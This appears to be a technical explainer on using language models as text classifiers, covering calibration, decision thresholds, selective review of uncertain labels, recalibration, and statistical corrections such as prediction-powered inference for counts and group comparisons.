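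The result gives a baseline for detecting look-ahead bias but doesn't measure it, because the study had no older articles to compare. If a model predicts next-day prices much better than chance on old news but only at chance on new news, the difference probably comes from memory. Masking the names of companies and people and removing dates might reduce the bias in older articles, but a distinctive event can still identify a company. Users of newer models also have to move the test period forward with each release.

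### Averaging over prompts, samples and models

A user can combine labels from several wordings and runs instead of relying on one of each. For a task with one label per text, Camuffo and colleagues recommend writing the question in three to five ways and running each wording 20 times on each of two models from different families. The majority label of the 20 runs becomes the label for that wording, the majority of the wordings becomes the model's label, and the two models' labels are then combined. With five wordings, this takes 200 requests per text. Their minimum is three wordings, ten runs and one model, or 30 requests.

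The repeated runs are the easiest part to cut. They estimate how likely the model is to give each label, and a model that exposes its next-token probabilities gives the same information in a single pass, as long as it doesn't reason first. Varying the wording adds more because it reveals the differences that Typedbench measured. Texts that get different labels under different wordings are also good candidates for a person to read. If two models are used and the votes split evenly, a person has to read the text anyway.

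Averaging across wordings or models removes only the errors they don't share. If three wordings each mislabel 10% of texts, their majority vote is wrong on 2.8% when the errors are independent, but on 10% when all three fail on the same texts. Models share many of their errors, and wordings of one rule given to one model probably share even more. Megahed and colleagues found that the majority vote of their 14 models did not materially improve the match with either the news service's labels or share prices. Averaging also can't remove look-ahead bias if every model was trained on reports of the same collapse.

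Averaging across models or prompts is also misleading if the answers are to different questions. Camuffo and colleagues asked six models 20 times each which of two business plans was more likely to succeed. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose plan A every time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose plan B 85% of the time, so the result of a vote would depend on which other models were included. Changing the role in the prompt from founder to environmental activist moved the result by 85 points, but an activist and a founder may reasonably differ, so an average over roles has no clear meaning. These figures come from a single pair of plans and a question without a correct answer, so they show how far such results can move but not how far they usually do.

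Averaging over prompt wordings therefore makes sense only if a careful reader would give the same answer to all of them. If models from different families still disagree on many texts, researchers should review the labelling rules before taking a vote among the models. They should also fix the wordings in advance, because the choice of prompt can change a study's findings, and a researcher who tries many prompts may be tempted to keep the one that gives the result they want.

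## Deciding when to trust the model's confidence

Many classifiers return a number with each label, such as "complaint, 0.92". A program can use that number to decide which labels to act on and which texts to send to a person. This works only if labels with high numbers are right more often than labels with low ones. Some uses also need the numbers to be accurate, so that labels scored 0.92 are right about 92% of the time.

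### Measuring calibration

A classifier is calibrated if 90% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.9 are right, 60% of those it gives with a confidence of 0.6 are right, and so on for every level. It is overconfident if fewer are right, and underconfident if more are.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. Testers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often 15 of equal width, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of answers that are right. They average the gaps, weighting each bin by its share of the answers. Suppose a model gives 100 answers with 0.9 confidence, of which 75 are right, and 100 with 0.6 confidence, of which 60 are right. The gaps are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.075.

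Even a perfectly calibrated model would show some error on a sample of this size. If 100 answers each have a 90% chance of being right, 87 or 93 will often be right by chance, and the measure counts a gap in either direction. For the two groups above, this chance error, or floor, would average about 0.03. In Typedbench, Sharma and colleagues estimated the floor for each question by keeping the model's confidence figures and drawing random outcomes to match them 200 times. With 500 texts, the floor ranged from 0.002 where the model was nearly certain of every answer to 0.049 on graded questions where its probabilities were spread out. The paper divides each measured error by its floor, so a perfectly calibrated model scores 1 on average and up to about 1.5 by chance. The model in the example scores about 2.4.

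The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability a model gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Lower scores are better. Unlike the calibration error, the Brier score penalizes a model that gives every text the same probability, even if that probability is correct on average.

### Three kinds of confidence

A model can state its confidence in text, usually because the prompt asks for it. Earlier research found that these figures tend to be too high, but this varies by model. In *Calibrated Decisions at Scale* (Rafe and Das, 2026), two general language models from different companies gave probabilities for 2,465 questions about police reports of road crashes in Texas. Only one model's probabilities were calibrated.

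The second kind comes from the model's next-token probabilities. These measure how likely the model is to write a given word, which isn't quite how likely the label is to be right. They become less useful if the model reasons before it answers. Pospisil (2026) points out in *LLM Classification Is Feature Engineering* that the verdict's probability can then go to 0 or 1, because the reasoning has already settled which word comes next.

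The third kind is the probability that typed-decision models such as Jev are trained to give. Rafe and Das note that TypeSafe AI has published no measurements of how well Jev's probabilities match outcomes.

A model's confidence can be quite different depending on whether you read its next-token probabilities or have it write the probabilities out. *Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) took 160 texts with three possible labels each and asked both whether each label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities should add up to 1. For Qwen3.8-27B, the sum was off by an average of 0.293 with next-token probabilities and 0.122 with written ones. For Jev, it was off by 0.064, about five times what the variation between identical requests would produce. Based on its next-token probabilities, Qwen answered "no" to both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. A calibration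 test of "Is this a complaint?" therefore doesn't cover "Is this free of complaints?", even on the same messages.

### Setting a threshold from the costs of errors

A program that simply takes the more probable of two answers treats both kinds of error as equally bad. If they aren't, the threshold should follow from their costs. Suppose a missed complaint costs a company nine times as much as a false alarm. For a message with a 20% chance of being a complaint, ignoring it costs 0.2 × 9 = 1.8 units on average and flagging it costs 0.8 × 1 = 0.8, so the program should flag it. At 5%, ignoring costs 0.45 and flagging 0.95. The two are equal at

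threshold = cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss) = 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1

so the program should flag everything above 0.1. The formula assumes calibrated probabilities. If messages that score 0.15 are really complaints only 3% of the time, the rule will flag too much.

A company that can't estimate the cost of its errors can choose the threshold that gives the best F1 on labelled texts. Deußer and colleagues did this in steps of 0.01 on 1,000 labelled examples for each dataset, then applied the thresholds unchanged to the test texts. With a separate threshold for each of eight kinds of unfair clause in terms of service, micro-F1 rose from 0.50 to 0.75 for Jev and from 0.58 to 0.76 for Qwen. The gains come from correcting the models' tendency to answer "yes" too often on lists of rare labels. Across the three datasets with such lists, Jev's average probability of "yes"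 was 20.9%, but only 4.1% of the labels applied. For the 28 emotions in GoEmotions, the median of its best thresholds was 0.86.

Sometimes the threshold needs to go down instead. On the 116 texts used to test for prompt injections, every text that Jev flagged at a threshold of 0.5 was an attack, but Jev caught only half of the attacks. It ranked attacks above other texts almost perfectly, so a lower threshold would have caught many more with few false alarms.

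Tuning the threshold can't help if the model barely separates the two classes. Jev's F1 for identifying void German contract clauses stayed at 0.204 after tuning. Tuning can also make results slightly worse, as when Qwen's F1 for detecting attempts to bypass a chatbot's safety rules fell from 0.743 to 0.726.

The main danger is tuning the threshold on too few examples of the rare label. For each of 16 facts about the crashes, Rafe and Das chose the threshold on half of the labelled reports and tested it on the other half. For unbelted occupants, F1 seemed to rise by 0.42, but only five of the labelled reports mentioned one, and the result varied widely between splits. None of the ten facts with at least 20 positive examples and a fairly steady threshold gained as much as 0.05. Twenty examples of the rare label is a sensible minimum, which means labelling about 1,000 random texts if 2% of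 them have that label.

### Accepting the surest answers

Selective prediction means accepting the answers the model is surest of and passing the rest to a person or a stronger model. It needs only a good ranking, in which wrong answers tend to have lower confidence than right ones. Even a badly calibrated model can provide that. Deußer and colleagues ranked Jev's answers by confidence and measured its accuracy on the surest 80% and the surest half:

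| Dataset | All answers | Surest 80% | Surest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, film reviews, 2 labels | 96.4% | 98.9% | 99.5% |
| AG News, 4 topics | 88.5% | 94.2% | 95.3% |
| Banking77, 77 intents | 79.7% | 88.8% | 96.3% |
| Financial PhraseBank, 3 labels | 73.0% | 79.6% | 88.7% |
| Emotion, 6 labels | 58.5% | 64.2% | 73.3% |

On Banking77, the half of the answers with lower confidence must have been only 63% accurate, so a bank's staff would catch about nine in ten errors by reviewing only that half. Qwen's higher-confidence half on the same dataset was 94.5% accurate, so an open model can also be used to decide which answers need review. On Emotion, more than a quarter of even the highest-confidence answers were wrong, and no threshold in this range would make them safe to accept without review.

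Gemma-4-E4B's confidence separated correct answers from errors less well than Qwen's. On ANLI, a dataset of deliberately difficult questions about whether one text follows from another, accuracy on the most confident half of answers was 63.2% for Gemma and 88.0% for Qwen.

The program needs a fixed confidence cut-off before the texts arrive. You can find it by sorting a labelled sample from most to least confident and moving down the list until the error rate among the accepted answers reaches your limit. With a limit of 5%, Sharma and colleagues could accept 80% of Jev's answers on Typedbench's ticket priorities, 20% of those from the 9-billion-parameter Kev and 8% from the 4-billion-parameter version. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers chose and tested the cut-off on the same tickets.

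Confidence is unreliable when the text lacks needed information or the right label is missing from the list. When Sharma and colleagues removed the customer's account type from the tickets, two neighbouring priorities fitted equally well, but Jev gave one of them an average probability of 0.89. The Kev models spread their probability more evenly. When the correct department was missing and there was no "none of the above" option, Jev's average confidence was 0.89, compared with 0.99 on ordinary tickets. The largest Kev's fell from 0.91 to 0.43, so a confidence cut-off would catch most of these tickets with that model but miss many with Jev.

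Passing uncertain answers to a stronger model may also save less than the share of replaced answers suggests. Sharma and colleagues had the English version of Laya answer eight questions about each of 500 emails, then had Jev, a stronger model, answer again wherever Laya's confidence was below 0.7. This replaced 34% of the answers and raised accuracy from 70.6% to 85.8%, while replacing the same share at random raised it to 80.4%. But every email had at least one uncertain answer, so every email still needed a call to Jev.

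For rare categories, a limit on the overall error rate is almost meaningless, because a program that flags nothing would usually meet it. Rafe and Das instead asked what share of Jev's flagged reports a person must read so that at least 90% of the flags accepted unread are right. Using labels from people who had read the reports, they found the share was 0% for tired drivers, 14% for medical emergencies, 19% for mentions of a witness and 72% for driving the wrong way.

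Finding the reports the model missed requires reading some of the unflagged ones too. The share was also 0% for vehicle defects, because 96% of Jev's flags were right, but Jev had found only 54% of the reports that mentioned a defect.

### Is Jev overconfident or underconfident?

The calibration errors from Deußer and colleagues depend heavily on which answers go into the average:

| Answers included | Jev | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-E4B |
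|---|---|---|---|
| All answers to 22 multiple-choice datasets | 0.028 | 0.063 | 0.208 |
| All answers to 8 yes-or-no datasets | 0.052 | 0.113 | 0.123 |
| Many yes-or-no questions about one text | 0.168 | 0.119 | 0.161 |
| Average over 33 datasets, each counted equally | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.184 |

Gemma is clearly overconfident. On the multiple-choice datasets, its confidence averaged 93.6%, but its accuracy was 72.8%. Jev's lead over Qwen comes mainly from a few very large datasets, several of them multilingual, and disappears when every dataset counts equally. Jev's error ranged from 0.003 for identifying languages to 0.279 for Emotion, so someone with a single classification task should not expect its pooled error of 0.028.

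Jev's confidence exceeded its accuracy on 20 of the 22 multiple-choice datasets. But Sharma and colleagues found Jev underconfident on all six of their main questions about support tickets and phishing emails. Both teams tested version 1.13.0 and measured calibration with 15 equal-width bins, so neither the version nor the measure explains the difference.

Jev's apparent underconfidence is partly a result of its high accuracy. It got at least 98% right on five of the six Typedbench questions, and a model that is always right can't be overconfident, because any confidence below 1 counts as too low. The ticket-priority question is better evidence of underconfidence because it is harder. Jev's accuracy on that question was above its stated confidence at every level, and its calibration error was 2.2 times the floor.

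Another difference is that Typedbench's rule-based labels are never wrong by accident, while some of the Bonn datasets have noisy labels. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question with 0.95 confidence and is truly right 95% of the time, but 10% of the reference labels are wrong. It will match the labels only 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 86% of the time and look overconfident. Jev's largest error was on Emotion, whose labels come from hashtags. Noise can't be the only cause, because Jev was also overconfident on a test in 18 languages, 16 of them African, where poor understanding of the languages is the more likely problem.

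Molas (2026) offers a third explanation in the blog post *Jev can't be calibrated*, which argues that calibration is a property of a model and a set of texts together. Jev returns the same probability for the same text and question, whatever mix of texts a company has. Suppose half of one company's emails are spam, and 70% of its emails that score 0.7 are spam. The odds that such an email is spam are 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33. A second company gets the same kinds of spam and ordinary emails, but only 5% of its emails are spam. The odds there are 2.33 × 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.12, so only about 11% of its emails that score 0.7 are spam, and Jev can't be calibrated for both companies.

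Jev's results on yes-or-no questions fit this account. On the eight Bonn datasets, 51.8% of the answers were "yes" and Jev's average probability of "yes" was slightly low, at 46.5%. On the crash reports, the facts applied in only 2.7% of cases and Jev's average was 4.8%. The calibration error on the crash reports was 0.023, which looks good only because all the probabilities were small. Jev returns probabilities in steps of 0.01 and never returned 0 in 2.4 million answers, so the lowest it gave was 0.01. It therefore overstates the average for anything that occurs in fewer than one text in a hundred.

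The mix of texts matters mainly when the model's confidence is low. When Sharma and colleagues raised the share of angry customers from 20% to 50% to 80%, Jev's average probability of anger rose from 23% to 50% to 77%, and all its answers were right. Laya's average rose only from 14% to 36%, and its accuracy fell from 92% to 60%.

Calibration depends on the question as well as the texts. On the same 300 messages to a chatbot, Jev was overconfident when identifying the kind of attack and underconfident when grading the risk. Molas is right that no model can be calibrated for everyone, but a calibration result covers even less than he suggests, because it holds only for one model, one set of texts and one question.

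### When the probabilities cost more than the top answer

Whether a model is overconfident or underconfident matters once a program acts on its probabilities. Sharma and colleagues assigned a penalty of two for each level a ticket's priority was too low and one for each level it was too high. Suppose the model gives 0.6 to level 2 and 0.4 to level 3. The expected penalty is 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for choosing level 2 and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for choosing level 3, so a program that minimizes the penalty chooses level 3. But if the model is underconfident and level 2 is really right 85% of the time, the expected penalties are 0.15 × 2 = 0.3 for level 2 and 0.85 × 1 = 0.85 for level 3, so level 3 is the worse choice.

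With Jev, following the cost rule instead of taking the model's top answer raised the cost per 10,000 tickets from 1,080 units to 2,300, because most of the tickets that the rule moved were already right. The same happened with the 9-billion-parameter Kev, where the cost rose from 4,780 to 7,960. But the rule cut the cost from 8,980 to 5,000 for the 4-billion-parameter Kev, whose top answers were often wrong.

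The result was more extreme on the phishing test, where the rule flagged 498 of the 500 emails. A missed attack counted as much as 20 false alarms, so the threshold was 1/21, or 4.8%, and Jev gave nearly all legitimate emails a phishing probability above that. The published costs work out to 241 false alarms for the rule and 8 missed attacks, equivalent to 160 false alarms, for Jev's top answers. The rule's loss to the top answers is less certain here than on the tickets, because it came from a single email template and was no longer statistically significant when the researchers resampled whole templates.

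Jev's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones well on both tasks, so neither result means that a program should always take the top answer. The losses came from using the raw scores as if they were calibrated.

### Recalibrating on your own texts

A sample of labelled texts can be used to correct the model's probabilities. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, raises each option's probability to the power of 1/*T* and rescales the results to add up to 1, which leaves the top answer unchanged. A program picks the *T* that makes the sample's labels most probable. Values above 1 correct overconfidence, and values below 1 correct underconfidence. With *T* = 2, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.75 and 0.25. With the *T* of 0.66 that Sharma and colleagues fitted to Jev's ticket priorities, 0.8 and 0.2 would become 0.89 and 0.11.

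Temperature scaling can't correct a model that says "yes" too readily, because it moves a yes-or-no probability only towards or away from 0.5. Platt scaling can, because it fits a logistic regression with two numbers, *a* and *b*:

log-odds of the new probability = *a* + *b* × log-odds of the old one

Rafe and Das fitted this formula to all 16 facts about the crashes together. For the raw probabilities, *a* was −0.82 and *b* was 1.63, so a raw probability of 0.9 becomes 0.94, 0.5 becomes 0.31 and 0.1 becomes 0.01. If a company's complaint scores were off in the same way, its threshold of 0.1 for the corrected probability would correspond to a raw score of 0.30.

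Three people provided the labels for this, making 2,416 usable judgments in about 3.4 hours each. The researchers fitted the correction on half of the reports, measured the calibration error on the other half, and repeated this with 50 different splits. The error fell from 0.0231 to 0.0069. Fitting separate corrections for the 11 facts with at least 20 positive examples improved calibration for ten of them and made it slightly worse for vehicle defects.

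If a classifier returns only labels, a logistic regression can estimate a probability for each one. Pospisil had Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite label 4,618 tweets as ironic or not. Treating its labels as certain gave a Brier score of 0.259 on the 784 test tweets, worse than the 0.25 from giving every tweet a 50% chance of being ironic. A regression fitted on the other tweets estimated a 0.687 probability of irony for tweets labeled "ironic" and 0.188 for those labeled "not". The regression can also use other facts about a text, such as its source or length.

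Pospisil describes the result as calibrated, but the published test scores imply otherwise. About 61% of the test tweets that the model called ironic were ironic, as were about 4% of those it called not ironic. The fitted values for these two groups, 69% and 19%, suited the training tweets but were too high for the test tweets.

Molas estimates that a few hundred labelled examples can be enough for Platt scaling. They should be a random sample of the texts you will classify, or be weighted if you oversampled a rare label. It is best to fit on one half and check on the other, then swap, keeping each customer's texts in the same half. The check should compare the calibration error and the Brier score before and after scaling. With 250 texts spread evenly over five bins between 0.5 and 1, even a perfectly calibrated model would show an error of about 0.045, so a check of that size can detect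 an error of 0.15 but can't distinguish 0.03 from 0.05. The final test set has to stay out of the fitting.

A correction for one question shouldn't be reused for another. When Sharma and colleagues chose a threshold on the question about angry customers and applied it to phishing, Jev lost no accuracy, but the 4-billion-parameter Kev lost 11 points and the smallest Kev lost 24. A correction also shouldn't be reused with a reworded prompt or a new version of the model, since either can change the probabilities.

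## Using the labels in a count or a comparison

A support desk acts on each label, but a manager or researcher usually counts the labels to find out what share of messages are complaints, or whether one product gets more complaints than another. A classifier that labels most texts correctly can still get these answers wrong, because the complaints it misses may not cancel out the other messages it mislabels as complaints.

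### Why a total can be wrong

The model in the 400-message example caught 30 of the 40 complaints and raised 20 false alarms, so it labeled 12.5% of the messages as complaints when the true share was 10%. The total is right only when misses and false alarms are equal in number. A model with 20 misses and 20 false alarms would get the total exactly right, even though its accuracy would be lower, at 90% instead of 92.5%.

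Running the same model on more messages doesn't correct the error. On 100,000 similar messages, the estimate would be very close to 12.5%, which is still wrong, and its margin of error would be tiny.

The size of the error depends on recall, which is 75% here, and on the false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary messages that the model flags, which is 20 / 360 = 5.6%:

reported share = recall × true share + false-alarm rate × (1 − true share)

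| True share of complaints | Share the model reports |
|---|---|
| 2% | 6.9% |
| 10% | 12.5% |
| 20% | 19.4% |
| 30% | 26.4% |

The total is too high when complaints are rare, because false alarms outnumber misses, and too low when complaints are common. Changes in the reported share are also smaller than the real changes. Each real change is multiplied by recall minus the false-alarm rate, which is 0.69 here, so if complaints rose from 10% to 20%, the reported share would rise by only 6.9 points.

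Turning the formula round gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since the 1970s, the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this is (12.5 − 5.6) / (75 − 5.6), or 10%. The result matches the labelled share exactly because the error rates come from the same 400 messages. The correction is useful for unlabelled messages. If the model flags 13.2% of 100,000 of them, the corrected share is 11.0%.

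*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used this correction to estimate how often different reviewers of the same scientific paper make similar points. The researchers first tested GPT-5.4 on 164 labelled pairs. It recognized 61 of the 70 similar pairs and wrongly matched 3 of the other 94, a false-alarm rate of 3.2%. They then corrected its labels for 65,704 pairs, assuming the same error rates held for all of them. Any reported share below 3.2% gives a negative corrected figure, which they set to zero. A model with that false-alarm rate can't measure a category that makes up 1% of the texts unless the labelled sample is large enough to estimate the rate very precisely.

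The correction fails when the model flags nothing, because zero divided by the recall is still zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a language model checked an automated agent's conversations for faults and reported none in one batch, so only people reading that batch could estimate how many faults it contained.

Adding up the model's probabilities instead of its labels avoids these errors only if the probabilities are calibrated for the same mix of texts. Jev's probabilities were too high on the crash reports.

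### Comparing two groups

An error that is the same everywhere shrinks a difference between groups but doesn't create one. The greater danger is a model that makes more errors on one group than on the other. Say two products each get complaints in 10% of their messages, and the model catches 75% of the complaints about both. The first product is the one in the example, with a false-alarm rate of 5.6%. The second is a hearing aid, whose buyers often mention noise and trouble when they only want advice, and the false-alarm rate there is 11%. The model then reports

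- first product: 0.75 × 10% + 0.056 × 90% = 12.5%
- second product: 0.75 × 10% + 0.11 × 90% = 17.4%

The hearing aid seems to draw far more complaints, but the difference isn't real. With 2,000 messages per product, an ordinary significance test would give a p-value of about 0.00001, and more messages would make the false result look even more certain.

Camuffo and colleagues take the general argument from *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025). If a model's errors are related to the variable under study, the comparison is biased, even when the average error is small. High accuracy limits the damage in a simple comparison of shares. A model that is right on 95% of texts can create a false difference of at most 10 points between two equally large groups, for example if all its errors fall in one group and go the same way. But many real differences that people look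 for are smaller than that.

Correcting both groups with error rates measured on only one of them can make the comparison less accurate. If the company applies the first product's rates to the hearing aid, the corrected share is (17.4 − 5.6) / (75 − 5.6) = 17.1%. The false difference grows from 4.9 points to 7.1 because the correction divides it by 0.69.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case in which a shared correction reversed the result. Language models marked the exam answers of two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, as right or wrong. When Gemma 4 31B marked mathematics, its recall minus its false-alarm rate was 0.64 on one model's answers and 0.67 on the other's. In biology the figures were 0.18 and 0.53. Biology was the subject where the corrections failed, and a shared correction there gave the worse model a confident lead.

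Fiedler recommends measuring the error rates separately for each group and checking whether they differ by more than chance. But finding no difference is weak evidence that the rates are the same. With 200 labelled messages per product, the company would expect about 10 false alarms on the first product and 20 on the hearing aid, out of 180 ordinary messages each. Those counts give a p-value of about 0.06, so a difference in error rates big enough to ruin the comparison could easily be mistaken for chance.

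### How often wrong labels lead to wrong conclusions

The largest test of this problem is by Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*. The name comes from "p-hacking", which means trying analyses until one gives a significant result, but the researchers use "hacking" for any wrong conclusion that results from the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether deliberate or not.

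The researchers gathered 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science studies, covering stance, topic, tone, hate speech and political ideology, among others. Eighteen models labelled the texts with five to seven prompts per task, producing 13 million labels. The researchers tested 2,361 hypotheses of the kind a social scientist might have, each about whether a label is more common in one group of texts than in another, for example whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For every hypothesis they ran the same regression twice, once with the human labels and once with a model's, and compared the conclusions at the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

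The researchers counted three kinds of wrong conclusion: a significant difference that the human labels didn't show (a false positive), a missed difference, and a significant difference in the wrong direction. The overall risk is the average of two error rates, one for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and one for those where they didn't.

| Labels from | False positives | Missed differences | Wrong direction | Overall risk |
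|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.3% | 31.7% | 4.3% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 32.4% | 5.0% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 30.3% | 33.3% | 5.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.3% | 37.0% | 6.9% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25.8% | 59.1% | 15.7% | 50.3% |
| Labels drawn at random | 8.0% | 93.0% | 4.3% | 52.6% |

The strongest models therefore led to a wrong conclusion in about 31% of cases and the smallest in about half. The best open-weight models did as well as GPT-4o. Larger models missed fewer differences, but their false positive rate was no lower than the smallest model's. Random labels produced far fewer false positives than any model. This fits the hearing-aid example, because random labels seldom create a difference between groups, whereas a model's errors depend on the content of the texts, which differs between groups.

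The models' labels also gave the wrong size for differences. When a model's labels showed a significant difference in the right direction, the size of that difference was off by 41% to 77% on average, depending on the model. GPT-4o's labels came within 10% of the right size in only 2.7% of such cases.

Someone who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by choosing the right model and prompt. For 94.4% of the hypotheses with no significant difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. At least one combination hid the difference for 98.1% of the real differences, and at least one reversed it for 68.3%. With only the seven best models, the first two figures were still 69.7% and 68.1%. These figures count a hypothesis if any combination gave the wrong result, so they don't show how often a typical combination did.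 Eighteen models with five prompts each make 90 combinations, and if each had an independent 5% chance of a false positive, 99% of hypotheses would have at least one. The figures are a good reason to distrust a result whose author tried many prompts, but they are little evidence about a result from a single set-up chosen in advance.

### What predicted the errors

The researchers found that the strongest predictors of a wrong conclusion were whether the labels showed a significant difference, the task, and how close the result was to the significance threshold. When the p-value was near 0.05, error rates approached 70%. The risk ranged from 5% for detecting humour to over 65% for ideology, factuality and the framing of issues with some models.

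Accuracy was a weaker guide to the risk of a wrong conclusion than one might expect. A higher F1 went with fewer wrong conclusions overall, but a set-up with a weighted F1 of 93% still had a risk of 50% on one task, and a set-up with 96% had a risk of 16% on another. Agreement among the human labellers did not predict the risk at all. Including examples in the prompt, or describing the task in detail, made almost no difference on average. This is compatible with the figures on deliberate manipulation, since rewording a prompt can change a single borderline result without making the prompt better or worse in general.

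All these features together explained only 15% of the variation in errors. A user can't reliably tell from them which conclusions are wrong.

### How far the figures can be trusted

The models tested were the Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families and two versions of GPT-4o, all from 2024 and early 2025. The risk fell as models improved, and current models are better, so 31% is probably too high for the best models of late 2026. But the gains were smaller at larger sizes. In the Llama family, going from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters cut the risk by 14 points, while going from 8 billion to 70 billion cut it by only 5. The newer models in Hilbig's tests still disagreed with the reference labels often enough that their errors could differ considerably between groups.

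Dallas Card, in the blog post *Language Model Hacking*, accepts that the choice of model can change results widely but questions how the study measured errors. The study treated the human labels as correct, although the best models may be more reliable than some of the crowd workers and students who supplied them. About half of the hypotheses came from splitting the texts automatically, such as by length or by whether they contained a certain word. A word can influence the model's label directly, so these splits may produce more errors than the questions researchers ask in practice. Card also points out that almost any two groups of texts differ a little, so a "false positive" may be a small real difference that the human labels did not show. Random splits give a clean test, because any significant difference between the groups is false, but the study made little use of the ones it included.

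The significance threshold also inflates the count of wrong conclusions. If the human labels give a p-value of 0.04 and the model's give 0.06, this counts as a wrong conclusion, though the two results are nearly the same. Using labels from a second human team would sometimes change the significance too. Someone with a real question learns more from how much the estimated difference changes than from whether it stays significant.

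### Correcting with a labelled sample

A random sample of human labels can remove the bias without estimating recall and false-alarm rates. Prediction-powered inference (PPI) takes the average of the model's labels over all the texts and adds the average difference, human label minus model label, on the texts that people labelled.

In the running example, the model flags 13.2% of all 100,000 messages as complaints. On the 400 labelled messages, people flagged 10% and the model flagged 12.5%, so the correction is −2.5 points. The corrected estimate is 13.2 − 2.5 = 10.7%. This works even if the model is poor, because the labelled sample measures the model's net error. The labelled messages have to be a random sample, or be weighted to correct for how they were chosen.

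Design-based supervised learning (DSL) applies the same correction to each text's label, so that the labels can be used in a regression. In its simplest form, an unlabelled text keeps the model's label, 1 or 0. For a text that a human has also labelled, the researcher takes the human label minus the model's label, divides it by the text's chance of selection, and adds the result to the model's label. That chance was 400 / 100,000 = 0.004 here, so each gap is multiplied by 250. A false alarm becomes 1 − 250 = −249, and a missed complaint becomes 0 + 250 = 250. These values make no sense as labels for single messages, but averaging the labels over all the messages gives the corrected share. The corrections for 20 false alarms and 10 misses add up to −2,500, which lowers the share over 100,000 messages by 2.5 points.

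An estimate can still be imprecise after the bias is removed. Formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) give the standard error of each method, if the error rates found on the 400 messages hold for all the messages. The last column shows how many randomly chosen messages people would have to label to get the same precision without a model.

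| Method | Estimated share | Standard error | Worth this many labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 400 human labels alone | 10.0% | 1.50 points | 400 |
| Correction by recall and false-alarm rate | 11.0% | 1.86 points | 260 |
| PPI | 10.7% | 1.37 points | 480 |
| Tuned PPI | 10.4% | 1.17 points | 660 |

PPI lowers the standard error only from 1.50 to 1.37 points, so labelling 100,000 messages by model is worth about 80 more human labels, perhaps an afternoon's work. The older correction does worse than ignoring the model, because the model's recall and false-alarm rate are estimated from the 400 messages and dividing by 0.69 magnifies the errors in those estimates.

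The gain is small because complaints are rare. The model is wrong on 30 of the 400 messages, and only 40 are complaints, so the differences between its labels and the human labels vary nearly as much as the human labels do. If half of all messages were complaints and the model were still right on 92.5%, with errors split evenly between the two classes, PPI would cut the standard error from 2.50 to 1.38 points. The 400 labels would then give about the same precision as 1,300 labels without PPI.

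The tuned version, known as PPI++, gives the model less influence when it is less informative:

estimate = human share + λ × (model's share on all texts − model's share on the labelled texts)

This is plain PPI when λ = 1 and uses only the human labels when λ = 0. The best λ here is 0.57. The tuned version's gain over human labels alone depends on the correlation between the model's labels and the human ones. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses this correlation to plan how many labels a study needs. With very many unlabelled texts, each human label is worth about 1 / (1 − correlation²) human labels used alone. For yes-or-no labels this correlation is the Matthews correlation, which is 0.63 in the example, so each human label counts as about 1.66. Anyone who has scored a model on a test set can therefore work out whether having it label 100,000 texts is worthwhile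 before doing so.

PPI++ can lose its advantage when very few texts are labelled, because λ has to be estimated from those texts. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *No Free Lunch* that PPI++ does worse than the human labels alone if the correlation is too low for the sample size. For normally distributed data, the correlation has to exceed 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels, or about 0.05 for 400 labels and 0.21 for 25. Yes-or-no labels aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide for a classifier.

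Having people label more of the difficult texts could make better use of their time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), three models from different companies labelled 825 utterances, and the accuracy of their majority vote fell as their disagreement rose. DSL lets a researcher oversample such texts if every text has a known, nonzero chance of selection. Labelling only the texts on which models disagree breaks this condition and misses the errors that the models share. Baumann and colleagues found only minor differences between random sampling and two methods that favoured texts the model was unsure about, so simple random sampling is a reasonable default.

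### False positives against missed differences

On average, the correction also removes the false difference between the two products. But if the company labels 200 random messages about each, the standard error of the corrected difference is 3.1 points with plain PPI, 3.0 with the human labels alone and 2.5 with tuned PPI. Even with tuned PPI, the 95% margin of error is nearly 5 points either way, so if the share of complaints really were 4 points higher for the hearing aid, the company would usually fail to notice.

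Baumann and colleagues found the same trade-off across their hypotheses. When they used the models' labels without correction, or simply replaced some of them with human labels, the false positive rate was 30% to 38%. One correction method, confidence-driven inference, lowered the rate to the intended 5% with as few as 100 human labels, and DSL also lowered it considerably. But the corrections raised the share of missed or reversed differences by up to 60 percentage points. For this reason, the first version of the study, from September 2025, called them "largely ineffective". A revised version gives a milder and more accurate description, that the corrections can make the significance tests valid but cause them to miss more real differences.

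A thousand human labels, used without a model, led to wrong conclusions in about 20% of cases, fewer on average than any method that involved a model. Adding the model's labels helped mainly when there were very few human ones. Choosing the model by its score on the labelled sample, instead of using GPT-4o for every task, lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion by about 4 percentage points.

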